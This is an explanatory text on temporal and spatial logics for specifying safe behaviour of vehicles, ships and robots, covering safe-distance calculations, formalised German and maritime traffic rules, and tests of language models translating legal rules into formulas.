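# Temporal and spatial logics for specifying safe behaviour of autonomous systems in shared environments

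## What a formal safety rule is

Temporal logics are formal languages for describing how things change over time, and spatial logics are formal languages for describing where things are. Computer scientists began using temporal logic in the 1970s to reason about programs that run concurrently. Engineers now use both kinds of logic to specify how a robot, a ship or an automated car must behave among other agents, such as by keeping a distance, giving way, staying out of an occupied lane or reaching a destination. A rule in these languages has one exact meaning, so a program can check a recorded drive against it and a mathematician can try to prove that a controller satisfies it. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe sets of motorway and intersection rules that researchers have already written this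 way.

Ordinary traffic law lacks that exactness. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, point out that replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout the Highway Code would still leave it ambiguous. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, worked in two steps on the German rule that when a driver moves left to overtake "no following road user shall be endangered". Codification turns the sentence into a formula and leaves words such as "endangered" as undefined labels. Concretisation then defines each label in terms of positions, speeds and accelerations, which takes legal judgement as well as mathematics. German law, for instance, lets the overtaking driver make the follower slow down, provided the follower can do so safely. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore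 read "not endangered" as "at a safe distance", but how large that distance must be still has to be specified.

### States, traces and predicates

A state describes everything a rule might refer to at one moment, such as the position, speed and lane of every vehicle. A trace is a sequence of states over time, s₀, s₁, s₂, …, perhaps one every tenth of a second. The ego is the vehicle whose behaviour the rule governs. The trace also includes other agents, but the rule does not govern their behaviour.

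A predicate is a condition on a single state that is either true or false there: "the ego is in the left lane", or "the gap ahead is at least the safe distance". Given a definition of each predicate, a computer can go through a trace and mark every state with the predicates that hold in it. (Usage varies: Rizaldi and colleagues call the numerical record a "run" and keep "trace" for the resulting list of truth values.)

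### A safe distance in numbers

An ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s in the right lane of a straight two-lane road, behind a car travelling at 25 m/s. The gap between the ego's front bumper and the other car's rear bumper is 60 m. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, describes a safe distance only as one that is enough to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front brakes hard. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff observe in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that this description gives no figure to compare with a measured gap.

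Getting a figure takes assumptions. Suppose the car in front brakes at 5 m/s² until it stands still. The ego carries on at its old speed for a reaction time of one second and then also brakes at 5 m/s². A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The ego thus covers 30 m while reacting and 90 m while braking, and the car in front covers 62.5 m. The safe distance is the difference, 30 + 90 − 62.5 = 57.5 m. In general, with reaction time δ, ego speed and braking rate v_e and b_e, and v_o and b_o for the other car,

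$$d_{\text{safe}} = v_e\,\delta + \frac{v_e^2}{2b_e} - \frac{v_o^2}{2b_o},$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The gap of 60 m leaves a margin of 2.5 m.

This formula compares only the two places where the cars come to rest. It ignores everything in between, and that needs a justification, because cars can also collide on the way. The course of the braking supplies it:

| Time since the front car braked | Ego speed | Front car speed | Gap |
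|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 60 m |
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 52.5 m |
| 5 s | 10 m/s | 0 m/s | 12.5 m |
| 7 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 2.5 m |

The ego is faster than the car in front at every moment until both have stopped, so the gap between them shrinks until then. If there is still a gap when both have stopped, the cars never collided.

The argument can fail when the ego brakes harder than the car in front. Suppose the two speeds are unchanged, but the ego reacts instantly and brakes at 10 m/s² while the front car still brakes at 5 m/s². The ego now needs 45 m to stop and the front car 62.5 m, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. Yet with a gap of 2 m the cars collide after about half a second, because the ego closes in by up to 2.5 m before it slows to the front car's speed. Rizaldi and colleagues isolated this case with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of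 a proof, and derived a separate safe distance for it. The case cannot arise when both cars brake at the same rate.

Under its assumptions, the figure of 57.5 m includes no safety margin. From a gap of 57 m, the ego would need another half metre to stop and would hit the front car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) shows that, for a related distance formula, any smaller starting gap also allows a collision. At exactly 57.5 m the bumpers touch at zero speed, so some definitions require a strictly larger gap, including the one in *SanDRA* (2025), a method for checking a language model's driving decisions against formal traffic rules. The assumptions matter far more than this borderline case. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 81 m, and the same 60 m gap is much too short.

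### Joining predicates and placing them in time

A predicate describes one moment. Connectives combine predicates into larger conditions, and temporal operators apply a condition to the rest of the trace. In the table, p and q stand for any formulas.

| Symbol | Name | True at a given moment when | Driving sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬p | not | p is false | The ego is not in the left lane. |
| p ∧ q | and | p and q are both true | The ego is in the right lane and its indicator is off. |
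| p ∨ q | or | at least one of p and q is true | The left lane is free or the ego is in the right lane. |
| p ⇒ q | implies | p is false or q is true | If a car is ahead, the gap is at least the safe distance. |
| □p | always | p is true now and at every later moment | The ego always stays below the speed limit. |
| ◇p | eventually | p is true now or at some later moment | The ego eventually reaches its exit. |
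| X p | next | p is true in the next state | In the next state the brake lights are on. |
| p U q | until | q becomes true at some moment, and p is true at every moment before it | The ego stays in the right lane until the left lane is free. |

Many papers use G (globally) for □ and F (finally) for ◇. The "until" in the table is stronger than the English word because it also requires the left lane to become free at some point.

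Operators nest, and their order matters. ◇□(ego in right lane) is true if from some moment on the ego never leaves the right lane. □◇(ego in right lane) is true if the ego keeps coming back to the right lane, however often it leaves. Both formulas are easiest to read on an infinite trace. Recorded drives and planned trajectories are finite, so Rizaldi and colleagues use a version of the logic for finite traces, in which an event required by ◇ must occur before the trace ends. None of these operators measures time in seconds, but metric and signal temporal logic add that ability.

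### Trigger and consequence

Most traffic rules have the form "in situation S, do P". The usual formula for this is

$$\square(\text{trigger} \Rightarrow \text{consequence}).$$

In the safe-distance rule, the trigger is "a car is ahead of the ego" and the consequence is "the gap is at least the safe distance". In the overtaking rule of Rizaldi and colleagues, the trigger is "the ego begins to overtake" and the consequence is "the ego keeps a safe distance to the vehicle behind". Each rule joins the two with an implication. With ∧ instead, the safe-distance rule would require a car to be ahead of the ego at all times.

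An implication is false only when its trigger is true and its consequence is false. On a trace where the trigger never occurs, the implication is true in every state, so the rule holds vacuously. For example, a car alone on the road satisfies the safe-distance rule. The same is true of rules of the form □(P ⇒ ◇Q), in which every P must lead to a later Q, such as "whenever the ego signals, it eventually changes lane". Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, note that such a property holds on an execution in which neither event happens. A test report that a vehicle never broke its overtaking rule is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows how often the vehicle overtook.

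Rizaldi and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they formalised the German rule that an overtaking driver must return to the right lane as soon as possible. They wrote it as an implication in both directions, so the ego vehicle must merge back if and only if it has enough room. They then checked a trajectory from an existing motion planner. It satisfied the other overtaking rules but broke this one, because at some moments the ego vehicle had room to return and was not merging. Without the requirement to merge whenever there is room, the trajectory would satisfy the rule. So would a car that stayed in the fast lane permanently, because the remaining requirement applies only when a car merges.

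### Safety and liveness

Rizaldi and colleagues had to drop the direction that obliges the ego to act, and kept the one that only restrains it. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) drew a similar distinction, now established in computer science, between safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Earlier proofs had dealt with programs that compute an answer and stop. Lamport later recalled that few programs made of several interacting processes were supposed to stop, so the notions of a correct answer and of termination needed generalising.

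Alpern and Schneider defined the distinction between safety and liveness precisely. They treat a property as the set of infinite traces that satisfy it. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. "The gap is always at least the safe distance" is a safety property, because once the gap has fallen to 50 m where 57.5 m were necessary, the rule is broken whatever happens afterwards, and the recording up to that moment proves it. A property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "The ego eventually reaches its exit" is a liveness property, because the ego might still get there however long it has taken so far. With a deadline, as in "The ego reaches its exit within ten minutes", it becomes a safety property, because the rule is broken once ten minutes have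 passed without the ego reaching its exit.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the "until" property in the table combines the safety property that the ego does not leave the right lane before the left lane is free with the liveness property that the left lane becomes free. Engineers use "safety" more loosely. Sogokon and colleagues note that requirements that industry counts as safety-critical can include reaching a certain state, which is technically a liveness property.

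A shared road needs both kinds. A car that never leaves its parking space would satisfy a specification made only of prohibitions, such as distance rules. Moving cars can also get stuck even when each behaves correctly. *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (Schwammberger, 2018) examines a lane-change protocol in which a car first claims space in the neighbouring lane, much as a driver signals. The car turns the claim into a reservation only if no other car's claim or reservation overlaps it; otherwise it withdraws the claim. UPPAAL, a program that explores all behaviours of a timed model, confirmed for three cars on four lanes that no two reservations ever overlap. It also found a trace in which two cars forever claim the same space, withdraw, and claim it again. Schwammberger's repair makes a car wait between one and four time units before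 trying again, which prevents the two cars from blocking each other permanently. The repaired protocol is still unfair, since one car may get its turn far more often than the other.

### Four questions about one formula

Once a rule is written as a formula, people ask four different questions about it, and they can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

| Question | Condition |
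|---|---|
| Does this trace satisfy the formula? | The formula is true on the one given trace. |
| Does this system always satisfy it? | The formula is true on every trace the system can produce. |
| Can anything satisfy it? | At least one trace makes the formula true. |
| Can the ego satisfy it against others? | The ego has a strategy that makes the formula true whatever the other agents do within stated assumptions. |

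Checking a single trace takes the least computation. Rizaldi and colleagues ran their safe-distance checker over 3.9 million data points from a motorway in the United States in under three minutes, and 99.74% of the points passed. The high pass rate is partly due to the assumption that drivers react instantly. Without a reaction time, the safe distance in the running example would be 27.5 m instead of 57.5 m. A failed check means that a crash would have followed if both drivers had braked with full force.

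To prove that a system satisfies a rule on every trace it can produce, someone has to build a model of the system and either search all of its behaviours or write a proof. Recordings that satisfy the rule are not enough, however many there are. The time needed for exhaustive search grows quickly with the size of the model. One of Schwammberger's liveness checks took less than 2.7 seconds with three cars and 1025 seconds with four, and with five cars it had not finished after a day.

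A formula is satisfiable if at least one trace makes it true. "Always stay at least 57.5 m behind the car ahead, and eventually come within 40 m of it" is not satisfiable if the same car stays ahead throughout. The two requirements then contradict each other, so no vehicle design can meet both.

The ego may be unable to guarantee a rule even if the rule is satisfiable. Logicians call a formula realizable if some strategy of the ego satisfies it whatever the other agents do within the stated assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car in the middle of a motorway with other cars on all sides. "No collision ever happens" is satisfiable there and usually holds, but the central car cannot stop a neighbour from steering into it. Avoiding such positions would amount, in their words, to "staying in the parking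 lot". A guarantee about the ego alone therefore requires assumptions about the other agents, such as a limit on how hard the car in front will brake.

The safe-distance rule has the same weakness on the two-lane road. Suppose a third car, also at 25 m/s, moves from the left lane into the middle of the 60 m gap. The ego now has about 28 m to the car ahead instead of the required 57.5 m, through no fault of its own. A rule writer can assume that nobody cuts in like this, which is unrealistic, or give the ego a few seconds to restore the gap, which requires a logic that can express time limits in seconds.

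## Temporal logics and the traffic rules written in them

When another car cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle, a sensible rule gives the ego vehicle a few seconds to restore the safe distance. Engineers mostly write such rules in one of three logics. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, describes the order of events without measuring time. Metric temporal logic (MTL), which Ron Koymans published in 1990, adds time limits. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic published in 2004, also has time limits, and its predicates are inequalities over measured quantities such as speed.

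### Syntax and truth conditions

An LTL formula is either a predicate p or a combination of smaller formulas:

$$\varphi ::= p \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2 \mid X\varphi \mid \varphi_1\,U\,\varphi_2.$$

Whether a formula is true depends on the position i in the trace s₀, s₁, s₂, … A predicate is true at i if it holds in the state sᵢ, and ¬ and ∧ work as before. The two temporal operators refer to later positions:

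- Xφ is true at i if φ is true at i + 1.
- φ₁ U φ₂ is true at i if φ₂ is true at some k ≥ i and φ₁ is true at every j with i ≤ j < k.

The remaining operators are abbreviations, where ◇φ stands for "true U φ" and □φ for ¬◇¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at position 0.

MTL gives every state sᵢ a time tᵢ and every temporal operator an interval I. For φ₁ U_I φ₂ to be true at i, the moment k must also satisfy tₖ − tᵢ ∈ I. So ◇_[0,3] p means p is true at some moment within the next three seconds, and □_[0,3] p means p is true at every moment in that period. An operator without an interval covers the rest of the trace.

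STL replaces the list of states with a signal x(t), which gives the value of each measured quantity at every time t. Each predicate has the form f(x(t)) ≥ 0, and "until" becomes

$$\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2 \text{ is true at } t \iff \varphi_2 \text{ is true at some } t'\in[t+a,\,t+b] \text{ and } \varphi_1 \text{ at every time in } [t,t').$$

Here is the cut-in rule in all three logics, with a limit of three seconds where the logic allows one:

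| Logic | Formula |
|---|---|
| LTL | □(cut-in ⇒ ◇ safe) |
| MTL | □(cut-in ⇒ ◇_[0,3] safe) |
| STL | □(cut-in ⇒ ◇_[0,3] (gap − d_safe ≥ 0)) |

Suppose the third car leaves the ego a gap of 28 m and keeps driving at 25 m/s. The ego reacts after one second and brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s². As it slows, the distance it needs shrinks much faster than the gap, and after about 2.2 seconds the two are equal at 20.6 m. If it brakes at only 2 m/s², this takes about 4.2 seconds. The MTL formula accepts only the first drive, because the second misses the deadline. The LTL formula accepts both, and would accept a recovery after ten minutes. For a recording with ten states per second, one could imitate the deadline in LTL with "safe, or safe in the next state, or safe in the one after that" and so on for 30 steps, but that formula would be wrong at a different sampling rate.

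In MTL, "safe" is a label that another program has already computed, so a gap 2 m too short counts the same as one 20 m too short. The STL formula contains the inequality itself, so a program can also compute its robustness, which is how much a trace satisfies or violates the formula.

All three logics lack a way to write "every other vehicle", so rule writers evaluate the same formula once for each vehicle within sensor range.

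### Looking back in time

As a traffic rule, the MTL formula above has two weaknesses. A trace satisfies it even if the gap is long enough for only an instant and then shrinks again. It also leaves the ordinary safe-distance rule in force, and the ego breaks that rule the moment the third car arrives. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, solve both problems with operators that refer to the past. O_I φ ("once") is true if φ was true at some earlier moment within the interval I, and Pφ ("previously") is true if φ was true in the preceding state. In shortened notation, their safe-distance rule is

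$$\square\big((\text{ahead} \wedge \neg O_{[0,3]}(\text{cut-in}\wedge P\,\neg\text{cut-in})) \Rightarrow \text{safe}\big).$$

The inner part, "a cut-in now and none in the state before", is true only when a cut-in begins. The trigger therefore excludes any car that began to cut in during the last three seconds. Once those three seconds have passed, the ego vehicle must keep its distance at all times.

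Past-time operators also help with finite recordings. Suppose a recording stops one second after a cut-in, while the ego is still braking. The formula with ◇_[0,3] is false, although the ego had two seconds left, but the formula with "once" is true, because the exception still applies when the recording stops. At the start of a recording, however, past-time operators can make a formula too strict. The first state has no predecessor, so Pφ is false there under the usual convention, and an ego whose recording starts in the middle of a cut-in gets no extra time. The motorway recordings that Maierhofer and colleagues used last only several seconds, so such cases are common.

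Past operators also suit a program that monitors a car while it drives, because the program has no access to the future. One motorway rule of Maierhofer and colleagues forbids the ego vehicle to move into the rightmost lane if a vehicle ahead on the access ramp will eventually join the main carriageway. This is easy to check with a complete recording, but not during the drive. *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which translates Chinese traffic law into MTL, distinguishes three kinds of monitor that work during the drive. The first uses only what has happened so far, and cannot distinguish a simple lane change to the right from the start of an illegal overtaking manoeuvre. The second, which Yu and colleagues chose, also uses the ego vehicle's planned actions. The third adds predictions of what others will do, which gives the earliest warning but makes the verdict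 as unstable as the predictions.

### German dual carriageways in LTL

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, derived their formulas from the German road traffic regulations, the StVO, in three steps. They split each rule into a trigger and a consequence, negated every exception and added it to the trigger with "and", and then broke both parts down into predicates. Six rules came out of this:

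| Rule | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No passing on the right | No exception applies, such as dense traffic or an acceleration lane | The ego does not go from behind a vehicle to its right and then in front of it |
| Safe lane change | The ego crosses a lane boundary | It keeps a safe distance to the vehicle behind |
| Speed advantage | The ego passes a vehicle on the left | It is at least 10 km/h faster until it is in front |
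| Safe distance | Always | The ego keeps a safe distance to the vehicle ahead |
| Being overtaken | A vehicle is within 3 m on the ego's left | The ego does not accelerate by more than 0.5 m/s² |
| Zipper merge | The lane to the ego's right ends, and a car waits there to merge | That car ends up between the ego and the vehicle the ego was following |

The first and third rules describe a whole manoeuvre, and here LTL goes beyond a list of forbidden states. With a predicate for each relative position, passing on the right is the sequence

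$$\text{behind} \wedge X(\text{behind}\;U\;\text{right}\;U\;\text{in-front}).$$

Several of the numbers had no basis in the text of the law. The StVO requires a "substantially higher" speed for overtaking. A court had set the difference at 10 km/h for trucks, and Esterle and colleagues applied that figure to cars because they had no other. They found no usable value for "dense traffic" and chose eight or more vehicles within 20 m. They left out the rules on lane choice and right of way, and noted that the StVO does not reconcile the zipper merge with the right of way on the main carriageway.

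To test the formulas, they turned each one into a finite automaton, which reads the trace one state at a time and signals when the rule is broken. They ran the automata on recordings of human driving from the INTERACTION dataset, at one merging site in Germany and one in China. About 1% of vehicles at the German site and more than 2% at the Chinese site broke the zipper rule. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China. At both sites, roughly one in four lane changes left too little distance to the vehicle behind.

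That last figure depends on the denominator. A lane change triggers its rule for a single instant, so violations take up almost none of the total driving time. Esterle and colleagues therefore also divided by the time during which the trigger was true. They also use the resulting violation rate to check the formula, since a rate near 100% would probably mean the formula is wrong.

### Motorways and intersections in MTL

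For motorways, Maierhofer and colleagues covered more rules, drawing on the StVO, court decisions and lawyers' advice. Their rule on passing to the right forbids the ego to drive faster than a vehicle to its left unless one of three things is true: that vehicle is in slow traffic and the ego is only slightly faster, a broad line separates the two, or the ego is on an access ramp beside freely moving traffic. They put these exceptions in the consequence, joined by "or", whereas Esterle and colleagues put exceptions in the trigger. The two forms are equivalent, because "if A and not E, then C" is false in the same states as "if A, then C or E".

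Most of the decisions are made in defining the predicates. A vehicle is in congestion if at least three vehicles ahead of it in its lane drive at 10 km/h or less. Raising this threshold to 30 km/h gives the definition of "slow-moving traffic", and raising it to 60 km/h gives that of a "vehicle queue". "Slightly higher speed" means a difference below 20 km/h. None of these definitions resembles the "dense traffic" of Esterle and colleagues, although both sets of definitions interpret the same StVO provisions.

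Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| No driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
| No impeding of traffic flow | 99.79% |
| All tested rules together | 36.56% |

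Three more rules, on stopping, on reversing and U-turns, and on forming an emergency lane, reached 100%. The recordings contain no such situations, so these results show only that the formulas raise no false alarms.

The 62.92% is much lower than the 92% of the time for which Esterle's German drivers kept their distance, partly because a single lapse marks a whole vehicle as non-compliant. The required distance was short, though, because Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and full braking at 10 m/s² for the ego and 10.5 m/s² for the car ahead. For an ego at 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s, this gives a safe distance of about 24 m, compared with 57.5 m under the assumptions of the running example. An ego with 28 m left after a cut-in would already satisfy the rule.

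Intersections rely even more on past events. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, formalised five German rules there: the stop sign, traffic lights, right before left, priority signs and left turns. A driver who passes a stop line must have stopped beforehand:

$$\square\big((\text{passing line}\wedge\text{stop sign}\wedge\neg\text{traffic light}) \Rightarrow O(\square_{[0,3]}(\text{line just ahead}\wedge\text{standstill}))\big).$$

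The vehicle must have stood still (moving at no more than 0.1 m/s) for three seconds, less than 1 m from the line. In recordings from two German intersections, about 90% of vehicles satisfied the formula. Most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign, so they satisfied it vacuously. Among those that did pass one, more than a fifth must therefore have violated it. Many rolled through slowly, and others stopped on the line or just beyond it.

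For yellow lights, Maierhofer and colleagues use "since". The formula φ S ψ is true if ψ was true at some moment and φ has been true at every moment after it. The ego must not enter on yellow if

$$\text{can stop}\;S\;\neg\text{yellow},$$

that is, if it has been able to stop, braking at no more than 4 m/s², ever since the light turned yellow. Read literally, this leaves a loophole. A car that could have stopped but drives on will soon be too close to the intersection to stop. From then on "can stop" is false and the prohibition lapses, so the car may cross while the light is still yellow. The formula yellow S (yellow ∧ P¬yellow ∧ can stop) would close the loophole, because it tests the ability to stop only at the moment when the light changed.

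The priority rules needed a definition of "endanger". Rizaldi and colleagues had defined it by safe distance when one car overtakes another, but this does not work for crossing paths. Maierhofer and colleagues define it using the area that the two paths share. The ego vehicle must not be in this area if the other vehicle will arrive within one second, and must not enter it within half a second after the other vehicle was there. It must also not force the other vehicle, from less than 15 m away, to brake at 1 m/s² or more. Almost all recorded drivers satisfied the priority rule. The rule set excludes pedestrians and cyclists, so it covers only part of the difficulty of real intersections.

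### Collision rules at sea

The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions between ships, depend on the direction from which another vessel approaches. *Staying on Spec* (2026), a study of real-time rule monitoring, describes three cases for two power-driven vessels on the open sea: head-on, crossing and overtaking. If there is a risk of collision and the other vessel approaches from within 10° either side of the ego vessel's heading, the encounter is head-on. If the other vessel approaches from the right, the encounter is a crossing. Each case requires a vessel either to give way by manoeuvring or to stand on, keeping its course and speed unless a collision becomes imminent.

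In a temporal logic with time limits, a duty to give way has the form □(encounter ⇒ ◇_[0,T] manoeuvre), where T is the time the ship has to respond. The duty to stand on is harder to write because it has to end at the right moment. If it ends too early, both ships manoeuvre and may turn into each other, and if it ends too late, the ship standing on no longer has room to act when the other has failed to give way.

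The angles matter too, since each ship measures them from its own heading. If two ships are on a collision course at 15 and 10 knots, and the slower ship is 8° off the faster ship's bow, then the faster ship is about 12° off the slower ship's bow. The encounter is therefore classified as head-on from the faster ship but not from the slower one. A rule set for ships has to remain safe when the two classifications differ.

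Krasowski and Althoff published the first such formalisation in 2021, in *Temporal Logic Formalization of Marine Traffic Rules*. They built it from reusable predicates with adjustable parameters and evaluated it on real traffic data for more than 1,200 vessels in three coastal areas of the United States. Researchers have since used the formulas to train motion planners. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (Krasowski and Althoff, 2024) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward, because planners based on numerical optimisation have difficulty with temporal-logic constraints. *Falsification-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Motion Planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) writes the rules in STL and searches for situations in which the vessel under training breaks them. Training on these situations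 made the vessel's compliance more consistent in simulations with two vessels.

Formulas used to search for dangerous situations have a different structure from those that express traffic rules. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which describes dangerous road situations for testing, points out that rules mostly use "always", whereas descriptions of disturbances mostly use "eventually" and "until". A rule has to be true throughout the drive, while a disturbance such as a cut-in need only happen at some point.

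### A robot that hands over a cup

Time limits shorter than a second, and forces as well as distances, become important when a robot works within reach of a person. Suppose a robot arm hands someone a cup. Its sensors measure the distance between gripper and hand, the speed of the gripper, and the force with which the person pulls on the cup. A first rule in STL limits the speed near the person:

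$$\square\big(0.5 - \text{distance} \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 0.25 - \text{speed} \ge 0\big).$$

Within half a metre of the hand, the gripper may move at 0.25 m/s at most.

The second rule is that the robot must not let go until the person has a firm hold, say a pull of at least 3 newtons for 0.2 seconds. The obvious translation is

$$\text{closed}\;U\;\square_{[0,0.2]}(\text{pull} - 3 \ge 0),$$

and it is wrong in two ways. The right-hand side is already true at the start of the 0.2 seconds, provided the pull then continues. The robot may therefore open its gripper at the first touch, and the formula turns out true or false depending on what the person does next. "Until" also requires the pull to happen eventually, so the robot breaks the rule whenever the person changes their mind and walks away.

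Both faults disappear with a past operator. Write H_[0,0.2] φ for "φ has been true throughout the last 0.2 seconds". The rule then becomes a restriction on letting go, and a second formula adds the duty to let go promptly:

$$\square\big(\text{open} \Rightarrow H_{[0,0.2]}(\text{pull}-3\ge 0)\big), \qquad \square\big(H_{[0,0.2]}(\text{pull}-3\ge 0) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,0.3]}\,\text{open}\big).$$

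The first formula applies while the robot is holding the cup. "Open" has to mean the moment of release, because if it also covered the time after the handover, the robot would break the rule as soon as the person stopped pulling. Without the second formula, a robot that never let go would satisfy the specification, even while the person pulled on the cup.

### From legal text to formula

Maierhofer and colleagues rewrote each traffic rule in precise ordinary language before formalizing it, a step others have since adopted. They based the rewritten rule on the relevant statutes and court decisions, then chose predicates and composed a formula. Lawyers can check the rewritten rule even if they cannot read MTL.

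Some terms in traffic law are hard to define precisely. In *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022), Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues describe a large project by the German Aerospace Center with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company. The team found more than 160 rules in the StVO that bear on motorway driving and formalised 111 of them as requirements. Most of the others were definitions. The rules contained over 600 terms. The team assumed that a car's sensors could recognise about half of these directly, such as "vehicle" or "in front of", and used formulas to define the other half. It could not completely define just under 60 terms, about half of them because the legal concept is itself vague. As a result, only 62% of the 111 rules are completely formalised.

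For vague terms, Westhofen and colleagues wrote two definitions, and hence two versions of each rule. The StVO requires drivers to keep a sufficient distance "generally", which allows for exceptions that nobody can list in full. Two things can still be said about when the rule applies. It never applies to vehicles driving in a convoy, so "not in a convoy" is a necessary condition. It certainly applies to vehicles outside a convoy that drive faster than 10 m/s, so that is a sufficient condition. The version that safely detects compliance uses the necessary condition as its trigger, and the version that safely detects a violation uses the sufficient one:

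$$\text{compliant} := \forall f_1,f_2:\ (\text{preceding}\wedge\text{no convoy}) \Rightarrow \text{enough distance},$$

$$\text{violated} := \exists f_1,f_2:\ \text{preceding}\wedge\text{no convoy}\wedge\text{speed}>10\wedge\neg\,\text{enough distance}.$$

A car that follows too closely at 20 m/s outside a convoy violates the rule. If it follows just as closely at 8 m/s, perhaps while a queue starts to move, both formulas are false and the case goes to a lawyer. For a manufacturer, this is better than a threshold that always gives a verdict, because any verdict given is correct as long as the two partial definitions are. However, some situations get no verdict, and Westhofen and colleagues do not report how many. They built test scenarios for 26 of the rules.

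Lawyers and engineers can interpret even a simple term in a traffic rule differently. In an example by Westhofen and colleagues, a lawyer counts rail vehicles as vehicles, while an engineer trains the car's perception only on vehicles with road wheels. Both use the same formula, but near a tram the car will break the rule the lawyer intended. Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in Chinese law, where 25 of the 49 road traffic regulations concern how motor vehicles drive. These 25 include a duty to "not hinder" others but don't define the term.

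### Translation by language models

Because this work takes a lot of expert time, researchers have tried using large language models for parts of it. In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) tested models on 50 traffic rules paired with MTL formulas. The prompt listed the allowed operators and gave two worked examples, each of which broke a rule into phrases before assembling the formula. GPT-4 translated 72.91% of the rules correctly with this prompt and 43.75% without the intermediate steps. (These percentages correspond to 35 and 21 out of 48 rules, presumably the 50 without the two examples.) The weakest model, Bloomz, translated 22.91% correctly. The method was 50% accurate on six marine rules.

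All of GPT-4's formulas were syntactically correct MTL. Most of its mistakes were wrong connectives, and wrong predicates were the next most common. A syntax checker would not detect either kind of mistake. Wrong connectives are easy to introduce when translating ordinary English. For example, "At roundabouts and crossroads, give way" applies at either place, so the formula needs "or". With "and", the rule would apply only where a roundabout is also a crossroads, so it would hold vacuously almost everywhere.

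The newest of these tests uses a different target language, Prolog, which is a programming language for logical inference. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4.1 to translate rules in four stages. First, the model identifies who must do what under which conditions. Second, it describes the road scene, including whatever the rule leaves unstated. It then writes the Prolog clauses and finally puts the results into a standard format with an explanation. For the rule against overtaking across a solid white line, for instance, the second stage adds that the line separates two lanes with opposing traffic.

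The test set consisted of 20 rules about the solid white line, taken from German court decisions. The four-stage prompt got 15 right. A prompt with 19 worked examples got 12 right from the original wording, and 11 from a version that people had first rewritten in simplified, more logical English. The four-stage prompt got four rules right that the worked-example prompt had got wrong from the original wording, and got one wrong that the worked-example prompt had got right. With so few rules, that difference could be due to chance. Stronger models have also long since overtaken GPT-4.1, so the scores are weak evidence of what models can do at the end of 2026.

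One prompt again confused "and" with "or", this time for a lane marked for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. All three prompts failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because the output did not connect the narrow lane to the prohibition. All three also failed on two rules that do not tell a driver what to do. One states that crossing the line does not breach a different rule, and the other that a pedestrian may trust that no car will come along the wrong lane. Prolog has no temporal operators, and Zin and colleagues found that a rule such as "stop until the light turns green" tended to become a fixed prohibition with no end point.

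Experts make similar mistakes. Esterle and colleagues' rule on passing on the right has a printed trigger ending in "… ∧ ¬dense ∧ ¬built-up ∨ motorway". It should end in "¬dense ∧ (¬built-up ∨ motorway)", because the exception for built-up areas does not extend to motorways. Under the usual convention that ∧ binds more tightly than ∨, the printed rule would forbid passing on the right on every motorway, even in dense traffic. Maierhofer and colleagues' printed definition of unnecessary braking joins "the vehicle is braking" to the remaining conditions with ⇒ instead of ∧. Read literally, it classifies every vehicle that is not braking as braking unnecessarily. Their software cannot have used this definition, since 94.93% of vehicles passed the check. In Manas and colleagues' data, the reference answer for a rule about pedestrians and cyclists requires the ego vehicle to yield to "pedestrian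 ∨ bicycle", so a car could satisfy it by yielding to only one of them when both are crossing.

All of these formulas look reasonable when read, and the quickest way to find their errors is to run them on traces whose correct verdict is already known. Maierhofer and colleagues drew up such scenarios by hand for each of their intersection rules, and Manas and colleagues generated both lawful and unlawful trajectories. The braking definition would fail on a car that cruises at constant speed along an empty road. To catch the mistake about pedestrians and cyclists, the tester has to think of a trace in which both are present and the car stops for only one.

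## A logic of lanes and reserved road space

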